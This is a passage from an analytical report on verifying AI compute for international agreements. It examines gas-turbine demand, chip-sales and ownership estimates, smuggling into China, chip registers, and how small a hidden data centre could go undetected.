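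Siemens Energy reported no such slowdown in November. Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, puts the company's total backlog at €164 billion, which again covers much more than turbines. Its executives did not expect the US midterm elections to reduce turbine orders from data centres, and they also pointed to demand from other industries.

### How much of this is for AI

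In July, GE Vernova said data centres accounted for about 20 per cent of the gigawatts it had under contract, and traditional customers for the rest. It had about 100 customers in 26 countries. In December 2025, Strazik had expected data centres to account for about a third of the company's gas-power deals in the United States. The two figures are compatible because the first is worldwide and the second covers only the United States, which is building the most data centres.

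Siemens Energy's market forecast suggests a similar or somewhat higher share. The company expects customers worldwide to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, including a "base market" of 70 to 80 GW that comes largely from countries replacing coal with gas. That leaves 30 to 50 GW a year, or 27 to 42 per cent, for data centres and any other growth. Turbine makers benefit when investors associate them with AI, so they have little reason to understate data centres' share of demand.

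The true share could still be higher, because a maker sees only who signed the contract. If a utility buys a turbine to serve a new data centre on its grid, the order may count as traditional demand.

The order books are also very large compared with the AI industry's current needs. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold so far would need somewhat over 10 GW. GE Vernova's order book alone is roughly ten times that. Using the figure of 880 H100e per megawatt from Abilene, an analyst could turn the same 116 GW into very different amounts of compute:

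| What the analyst counts | Power | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|
| The whole order book | 116 GW | 102 million H100e |
| The 20 per cent attributed to data centres | 23 GW | 20 million H100e |
| The same share of one year's output at 20 GW a year | 4 GW | 3.5 million H100e |
| The same share of the 3 GW shipped in the second quarter of 2026 | 0.6 GW | 530,000 H100e |

Even the figure in the second row is about twice what all existing AI chips needed in January, and those turbines will arrive over several years. The last row is the most useful for tracking because it counts machines that have left the factory. Its figure still assumes that every data centre runs AI on chips like those at Abilene and has no spare turbines, and it leaves out data centres that run on grid power.

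A fall in gas turbine orders would not show that AI companies were slowing down. Manufacturers have years of orders left to fill, so deliveries could keep rising while new orders fell. GE Vernova, for example, plans to increase its output from 20 GW a year to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Developers might also have given up waiting for turbines and bought something else.

### Whether turbines could be a chokepoint

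Because so few companies make gas turbines, a government might try to use them to track data centres, or withhold them to slow construction. Tracking looks feasible. Siemens Energy sold 194 gas turbines in its 2025 financial year, so an inspector could check each sale, whereas chip makers sell millions of units. Each large turbine has a serial number, takes months to install and needs regular maintenance from specialists. Commercial databases already track individual turbines. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (2026) counts 90 GE Vernova turbines that started up in the United States from the start of 2024 to spring 2026, and subscribers can see the full list.

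Makers also know a lot about their turbines after they sell them. GE Vernova reports that its largest model line has 130 units running in 21 countries, with more than four million operating hours in total. If a maker shared the hours for each machine, a verifier could learn how much an on-site plant had run as well as where it was.

Withholding turbines would work much less well. Most buyers are utilities and industrial companies, and a general restriction would stop some of them from replacing coal plants. A restriction aimed only at data centres would leave the other buyers free to order, and many are waiting. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that the rush of American data-centre orders had led many other customers to postpone their decisions. A data-centre developer could still buy electricity from a utility that had bought a turbine.

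Substitutes weaken the chokepoint further. The shortage of gas turbines is pushing developers towards boilers, piston engines and fuel cells, which are made in other factories. A verifier who tracked only turbines would miss the sites that use these alternatives. Covering every type of generator would mean monitoring a market that also supplies hospitals, ships and factories.

The number of turbine suppliers is growing too. The Italian maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add 15 more. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, announced in December 2025 that Crusoe would buy 29 of its new 42 MW turbines. New suppliers may take years to deliver in quantity, so turbines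 could remain scarce for the rest of the decade. But turbine supply is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last longer, because it would stop being a chokepoint once competitors caught up.

The chokepoint also affects the United States more than China, which makes it less useful for an agreement between the two rivals. US developers rely on gas turbines because grid connections are slow and gas is cheap, and outsiders can already track data centres there through permits, company filings and commercial satellite images. China makes its own turbines and gets more than half of its electricity from coal. A Chinese data centre that ran on the public grid would not appear in the order books of GE Vernova, Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi.

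## What do chip shipments show, and how many chips are unaccounted for?

Unlike gas turbines, AI chips are bought almost entirely for AI, so an estimate of chip sales is close to an estimate of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI puts sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100e. Researchers can attribute more than three quarters of that total to named companies, but by the end of March 2026 they had traced only about a quarter of the total to specific data centres.

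### From design to server

Several companies help make each AI chip. Nvidia designs its own, and Google designs its TPUs with the American company Broadcom. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can currently do this at a comparable scale or yield. Assemblers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers.

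With so few factories involved, inspectors could count new chips as they are made and compare the count with the parts delivered. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so a packaging plant that received 800,000 gigabytes could make 10,000 H100s. If it declared only 9,000, the inspectors would ask to see the defective chips and the unused memory. Outsiders can already attempt a rough version of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates what share of the world's advanced processors, memory and packaging goes to the leading chip designers.

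This concentration is the best argument for tracking chips before tracking data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere.

Chips are harder to count once they leave the packaging plant, because Nvidia often sells to an assembler or distributor instead of the final owner. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for buyers in the United States and Europe. As Epoch AI points out, Nvidia's annual filing describes its figures for indirect customers as estimates, so even Nvidia doesn't seem to know exactly who ends up with its chips.

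### Estimating sales from revenue

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from their income:

Number of chips = revenue from AI chips / average price per chip

The method works best for Nvidia, which reports its data-centre "compute" revenue every quarter. The analysts subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services, split the rest among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divide each model's revenue by its estimated price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation that includes the chips at Abilene. At the analysts' assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is 262,000 to 333,000 chips, or very roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

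Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later provided a check on the model. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (mainly H100s and H200s) and six million Blackwells, excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure means three million chips. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell counts as about two and a half H100s, so if Huang's round numbers are exact, the model's total is about 850,000 H100e too low.

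Google's TPUs require more guesswork. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 financial year, and its executives say that 65 to 70 per cent of such revenue comes from custom processors. Meta disclosed spending almost $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip. The analysts add up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then allow for Broadcom's profit margin:

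Price = production cost / (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a margin of 60 per cent. Plausible margins run from 50 to 65 per cent, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. The same revenue could therefore mean over 40 per cent more chips at the lowest price than at the highest. The split between TPU versions is also uncertain, because the estimate relies heavily on conversations with industry experts.

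The worst published error was the analysts' January 2026 estimate that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million had "landed". Satellite images and company statements had suggested that two large data-centre sites held about a million of these chips, and the analysts scaled this up by guessing what share of Amazon's total the two sites held. The estimate for the two sites may well have been right, but it was a poor basis for estimating the total.

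For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, projected 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department only 200,000, though the department may have meant chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein expected more of the older, slower model, and its figures come to only about 390,000 H100e on the same conversion.

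Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median. Errors for different companies should partly cancel in the world total. But the total leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and various start-ups, which would probably add less than 10 per cent, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

The 20.2 million figure is also well out of date, because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Over 10 million H100e of the total were sold in 2025. If sales kept growing at the same rate, they would be about 25 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to about 45 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

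### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" to their owners. The figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), so the number of physical chips is different. The table breaks down the total, and the share for the five largest companies comes from Epoch AI.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
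| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

Google alone has about a quarter of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

"Traced" suggests that someone followed the chips, but for most of them the analysts only divided up revenue. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much of this comes from each company. Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of the revenue. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the correction is

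(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*).

If the companies that buy half the chips get a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, they receive about 3 to 6 per cent more chips than the average price implies. An estimate based on the average price is good enough to rank the companies, but a verifier could not use it as an inventory.

The estimate for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is partly based on power capacity. The company disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity in 2024, or 1.47 kW per chip. For 2025 it disclosed only the megawatts, and the analysts used those to estimate the number of chips. They estimated xAI's holdings from its two Colossus sites.

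Fewer chips can be matched to a building. On 31 March 2026, the sites in Epoch AI's database held 5.2 million H100e, or 26 per cent of the chips sold through 2025, again allowing three months for installation. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at 15 per cent. The database's coverage had risen to 44 per cent by September, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's estimate of 46 per cent, given earlier, is for 3 December. Given the interval around that estimate, the unidentified share could be anywhere from about a fifth to over two thirds. The database also misses many sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a lot of compute.

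The figures for March support Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips, because outsiders could attribute three times as much compute to owners as they could find in buildings. So does Amazon's case, where a statement about chips corrected an estimate based on sites. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell an inspector which building to visit. At least 10 million H100e had a known owner but no identified site.

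### Why unaccounted does not mean hidden

Most of the companies and institutions that own the 3.4 million H100e in the last group have no reason to hide them. Epoch AI thinks "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may own most of the group's Nvidia chips. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and they advertise for customers. Many probably also take part in "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments promote computing capacity in their own countries. Nvidia says these projects produced 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 and names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main countries. The group also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Most chips of one AMD model went to scientific computers, such as those at US national laboratories.

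Some chips that have an owner are not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 79,000 chips in stock at the end of 2025, waiting for data centres with power. Others were probably still at an assembler, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. Chips can also take weeks or months to install after delivery, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

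Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100e, including the Chinese share, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The sales data are not accurate enough to test this. An error of 5 per cent in the world total would be a million H100e, and the gap between the Nvidia model and Huang's statement is nearly that large. The unaccounted-for million could therefore be entirely due to an overestimate of sales, and the world total could also omit a real secret stock.

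A million H100e would still matter if one owner had them all, because a 10²⁷ FLOP training run lasting 100 days would need less than a third of them.

### Smuggling to China

Some of the unaccounted chips are almost certainly in China, because smugglers have evaded the restrictions that the United States has placed on exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 per cent of the world total and roughly a third of China's compute. It would also be about a fifth of the "everyone else" group in the table. Most smuggled chips presumably fall in that group, because the known routes run mainly through assemblers and small cloud companies.

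A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the analysts estimated separately how many chips were diverted and how many reached Chinese buyers. The diversion estimate starts from twelve cases in indictments and press reports, the smallest of which involves a student with six chips. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for most of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The study counts the missing 50,000 as possible diversions.

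The analysts then adjust for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They assume that investigators have found about 25 per cent of all smuggled compute, but allow for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. For every 100,000 H100e of real, detected smuggling, the true total would be 400,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, a million at 10 per cent and 125,000 at 80 per cent. They chose the central rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which end of the range is closer to the truth. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

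The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 distributors in 2024. The study assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for buyers who deal directly with smugglers. The median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The analysts combined the methods by averaging random draws from both, giving the diversion method more weight. This produces a narrower interval than either method gives alone, which would be justified if their errors were independent. But the published interval is probably too narrow, because several cases appear in both methods and both rely on some of the same reporting.

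Earlier estimates are lower but similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that smuggling is large enough to seriously undermine the export controls. CNAS researchers estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100e. These estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS method. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and trade data and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate diversion.

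### What would tighten the count

A compulsory register, like the one in the draft treaty, would help most. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes one covering both AI chips and the machines that make them. Owners could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, apart from limited time in transit. The register would therefore cover chips in warehouses, which satellites and electricity meters miss.

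Under Scher and Thiergart's simpler system, inspectors would visit each reported data centre and look for a random sample of the chips on the register. Sampling works well for this. Suppose an operator declares 50,000 chips but has secretly moved 5 per cent of them elsewhere. The chance that an inspector finds every one of 60 randomly chosen chips in place is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the inspector would discover the fraud about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of the chips were missing, a sample of about 300 would do the same. But the inspector can only look for chips on the register. Someone would have to compare the register with factory and sales records to find chips that nobody declared.

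Reporters found the discrepancy at Megaspeed by comparing the company's imports with what Nvidia had found at its sites, which shows why that comparison is useful. Supplier inspections are not enough by themselves. In another of the smuggling cases, a $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The order is still on Epoch AI's list, which leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the visit is not known to have stopped it. CNAS has drafted additions to the US export rules that would require companies to notify the government about AI chips.

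Customs data are less reliable. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10 per cent, but it recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3 per cent of the world total. Most of the other imported chips presumably arrived inside servers, phones and other products, which customs officials record under different headings.

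Epoch AI has used customs and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China's share is nearly twice that in the ownership table. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, because adding the median estimate of smuggled compute to Chinese companies' known holdings gives about 9 per cent. However, the customs estimate may cover a later period, so the similarity between the two figures could be partly coincidental.

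Malaysia shows how hard trade figures are to interpret. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese trade data that a user had posted on X. According to the data, Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. This raised suspicions that the country had become a transit point for China. But Malaysia was also building large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DayOne's site in Nusajaya, grew from 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. Import figures alone can't show how many chips stayed in the country. An analyst would also need Malaysia's export records and a count of the chips at its data centres.

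Location checks could reveal whether a chip had been moved after its sale. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends a message that only a particular chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to Beijing, but it could not distinguish between two buildings in the same city. Wasil and colleagues warn that an owner might modify the chip or fake its location, and that advanced chips already in circulation have no built-in mechanism for such checks. Scher and Thiergart estimated in June 2025 that secure on-chip systems were at least two years away.

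The United States does not yet require such checks. The Chip Security Act was still a bill at the end of November 2026. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will cover only exports, so a rival verifying American compliance with a compute limit would learn nothing from it about the chips installed in the United States.

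### Chinese factories, old chips and rented compute

Tracking chips from TSMC would miss those made in China. Huawei produced about 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025, but until US rules tightened, it used TSMC processors and imported memory, which should appear in those suppliers' records. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, has its chips made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, equal to only 29,000 H100e, but aims to sell 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

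Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. A verifier would therefore have more trouble getting into factories than finding them. Without inspectors at Chinese factories, it would have to rely on analysts' estimates, and those for Huawei in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Data on where the chips go are no better. For lack of information, a Federal Reserve (2026) study of AI-related imports treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

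Chips made before an agreement are a bigger problem for a register, though a temporary one. If registration had begun on 1 January 2026, it would have missed the 20.2 million H100e already sold. But at the growth rate given earlier, the register would cover over half of the world's compute by the end of the year. The old chips would also matter less as they wore out. Until then, they would provide more than enough compute to exceed any of the proposed limits.

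Even a complete register of chips and their owners would not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so neither appears among the large owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five leading developers, but many more customers rent chips. Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad. For example, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is a customer of Oracle's AI cloud. The smuggling estimate excludes these rentals because US rules generally allowed them when Epoch AI made the estimate.

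The rules have since changed. As of 19 November, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Licence applications could give the US government a list of sites and tenants, which shipment counts would not. But a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary in another country, so the government would also need cloud companies to identify their real customers.

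## How large an AI data centre could go undetected?

Satellite images would probably reveal an AI data centre with more than about 10,000 H100e (roughly 10 MW) if its owner didn't try to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded this in July 2026 by working out which evidence disappears as a site gets smaller. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Even 10,000 H100e would be enough to break two of the four proposed bans in 100 days.

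### Four sizes of site

The table follows their analysis for sites that nobody is hiding, at about 1 kW per H100.

| | 100,000 H100e (100 MW) | 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | 1,000 H100e (1 MW) | 100 H100e (0.1 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Rows of very large cooling machines | More cooling than the building should need | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Ordinary air conditioning |
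| Electricity records | One of the utility's largest customers | A steady load, like that of some factories | Thousands of similar customers | Millions of similar customers |
| Human sources | Many builders, suppliers and officials | Fewer | Few | Very few |

A site of 100,000 H100e would be somewhat smaller than Building 1 at Abilene. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power for that many H100s at about 130 MW, 30 per cent above the round figure in the table. The owner would need a large substation or a power plant, so the builders and a utility or fuel supplier would know about the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site this large difficult to hide, though not impossible. The roughly one million chips they leave unaccounted for would fill about ten such sites.

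The best clue to a data centre with 10,000 H100e is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The chips would fit into about 2,000 square metres, but removing 10 MW of heat takes large water-cooled chillers or a row of cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is a good reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof, because roughly 175,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings are smaller ones with a cooling tower.

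The utility's records would show a 10 MW load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can run around the clock. The utility would certainly notice the customer, but might not know that the customer was running AI.

Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1,000 H100e site use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten call these chillers unremarkable because hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have them too. Their statistics don't quite support the contrast with larger sites, since only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings have central chillers, the same percentage they treat as suspicious for cooling towers. The real difference is the amount of equipment, because a 10 MW site needs about ten times as much.

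A site with 100 H100e of computing power could fit in less than one full rack of recent Nvidia chips. It would need packaged air conditioners of a kind found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings, and its 100 kW power demand would not stand out among a utility's medium-sized customers. It could still do about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, more than the draft treaty allows for further training of existing models. An inspector would have to find such a site through chip records or an informant.

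Photographs from drones and planes show details as small as a few centimetres and can include the sides of a building, which helps an analyst tell one machine from another. But they show only the outside, and the country being photographed can refuse to allow the flight. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because computing hardware gives off so much heat. These images should help at large sites, but nearly all the electricity a building uses ends up as heat, so a 1 MW cold store would give off about as much heat as a 1 MW data centre.

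Some other signals can help confirm a suspected data centre but are poor ways to find one. Ground instruments can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from cooling fans and computers, but only if they are already near the right building. Even then, they may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. Internet traffic is also a weak clue, because chips training a model exchange most of their data inside the building.

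Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials among the human sources a verifier could use, and they think it could begin using these within a year. Smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they have fewer potential informants, and a verifier can't count on having one. But a single informant can reveal a site of any size, whereas even a sharp satellite image is no use if the building has ordinary air conditioning.

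### Why the line is at 10 MW

The figure of 10 MW comes mainly from one open study, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tested how well a program could recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The notes on one of the smallest describe it as a small university cluster.

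Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. If the program could detect half of such sites, it would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which the program stops detecting sites reliably could be anywhere in that range, such as 4 MW.

Engineers generally find large water-cooled plants economical only above 5 to 10 MW, which gives some independent support for a figure of about this size. Smaller sites usually lack this equipment, which is the most distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other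 countries' help, which suggests that it considers their current abilities incomplete.

The line could also be too optimistic. The study tested whether a program recognises a data centre in a picture, but a verifier first has to get a picture of the right place. Epoch AI usually starts from a tip, so its success with large sites is weak evidence of how well someone would do without one.

Searching for and checking more sites does improve coverage, though. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and now covers about 46 per cent, even though the total has grown a great deal. Many of the sites added since then were missing only because nobody had yet looked for or checked them.

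### False alarms

A search that finds every hidden site is of limited use if it also flags hundreds of innocent ones. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 per cent confidence, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They thought this was probably too low even then, because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centres that companies run for themselves. The search could also flag factories and hospitals with steady loads, as well as cryptocurrency mines. The EIA has identified 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, and the largest reach 500 MW.

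Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a rate of false alarms, so the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with a steady load above 10 MW, and five of them are undeclared AI data centres. A search method correctly flags 90 per cent of the undeclared sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

Correct alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alarms = 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Only about one in twelve of the method's alarms is correct. The draft treaty allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year, so inspectors would need nearly three years to visit every flagged site.

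A second method helps a lot if its errors are independent. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the verifier visits only the sites that both methods flag:

Correct alarms = 5 × 0.90² ≈ 4

False alarms = 995 × 0.05² ≈ 2.5

Most of the alarms are now correct, and inspectors could visit all the sites within a year. But they would miss, on average, one of the five undeclared data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent in this way. They are probably right about a paper mill, which has a steady load but doesn't look like a data centre. A Bitcoin mine has a steady load and a lot of cooling, so both methods would tend to flag it by mistake. If 30 of the innocent sites were mines that both methods always flagged, false alarms would rise from 2.5 to about 32.

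False alarms are a much bigger problem at 1 MW. Pilz and Heim's figures imply that somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that large, and many hotels, hospitals and cold stores use as much power. With 20,000 candidate buildings and the same five undeclared sites, a single method with the same error rates would produce about 1,000 false alarms. At twenty visits a year, checking them all would take 50 years. The assumed error rates are also optimistic, since Clymer's program missed all the small sites.

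A verifier can shorten the list of candidate sites by removing those whose purpose is already known. Utilities know what most of their largest customers do, and owners would declare their legal data centres under an agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections, which is easier than searching a whole country with no declarations to start from. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues similarly suggest combining images with suppliers' records, news and social media, then inspecting suspicious sites. They would also have inspectors compare declared data centres with their building plans to check that no room held undeclared chips.

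### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest thing to a real test of whether a government can find power-hungry computing on its own territory. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess numbers until one solves a puzzle and earns new coins. The network's hashrate is the combined speed of these machines, measured in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second, or EH/s. After the ban in June, the worldwide hashrate fell to 57 EH/s by the end of the month. It had recovered to 194 EH/s by late December.

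The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported that China's share of the network's computing power fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29 per cent in September, or 30.47 exahashes per second (EH/s). Its share was 21.11 per cent in January 2022, but the network had grown, so this was about 40 EH/s. If the machines used 50 joules per trillion hashes, a rough figure for that period, the September total would have needed about 1.5 GW, as much as 150 sites of 10 MW.

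The researchers themselves doubted that mining had really stopped and restarted, because finding or building places for that many machines takes time, and a month seems far too short. The Cambridge figures come from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the earnings, and pool operators can see only where a miner appears to be. The researchers think it more likely that many Chinese miners kept mining all summer while appearing to be abroad. The same data put 3.06 per cent of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97 per cent in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. They think such errors usually have only a moderate effect, except after a sudden shock like the ban. The zero for July and August is therefore almost certainly wrong, and the later figures may also be too low.

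Bitcoin mining in China continued after the 2021 ban. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), citing Reuters, put the country's share at 14 per cent, the third largest in the world. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) noted that public data did not show where in China the machines were, but its supply-chain sources kept mentioning Xinjiang, where brokers had been sending large batches of machines. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned more than half of its quarterly revenue in China, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to HackerNoon's *China regains 14 percent of global Bitcoin mining share in surprise revival*. Equipment sales gave outsiders evidence of the revival that they could not get from electricity records, which fits the argument for tracking AI chips from the factory.

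I don't think China's failure to find 1.5 GW of mining, even with its own utilities and police, shows that a foreign verifier would have no chance of finding a 10 MW data centre.

None of the estimates comes from electricity records, so they don't show how many mines the authorities could have found that way. HackerNoon also reports weak enforcement and suggests that officials may be tolerating the revival, in which case much of the mining was never hidden from them.

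AI training also differs from Bitcoin mining in how easy it is to detect. Each mining machine works independently, so miners can use many small sites. Developers have usually trained large models on chips that exchange data constantly, though that may change. This favours one big site, which is easier to find. However, anyone can estimate the total amount of Bitcoin mining from the public record of solved puzzles, so only its location is uncertain. A secret training run leaves no such record, so a verifier might not even know to look for one.

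### Measuring a Chinese site without permits

Epoch AI already knew where Huawei's Horinger data centre was, so this case tests how well analysts could measure a site rather than whether they could find one. They did not have the air permits that are so useful in the United States, and worked from seven high-resolution satellite images, Huawei's own documents and some local announcements.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, so the analysts concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. An estimate based on floor area would have included them. The other two zones together had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Applying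 the 76 per cent rack occupancy reported for the surrounding zone gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the four buildings to use once they are all running. Three are running now, with 170 MW.

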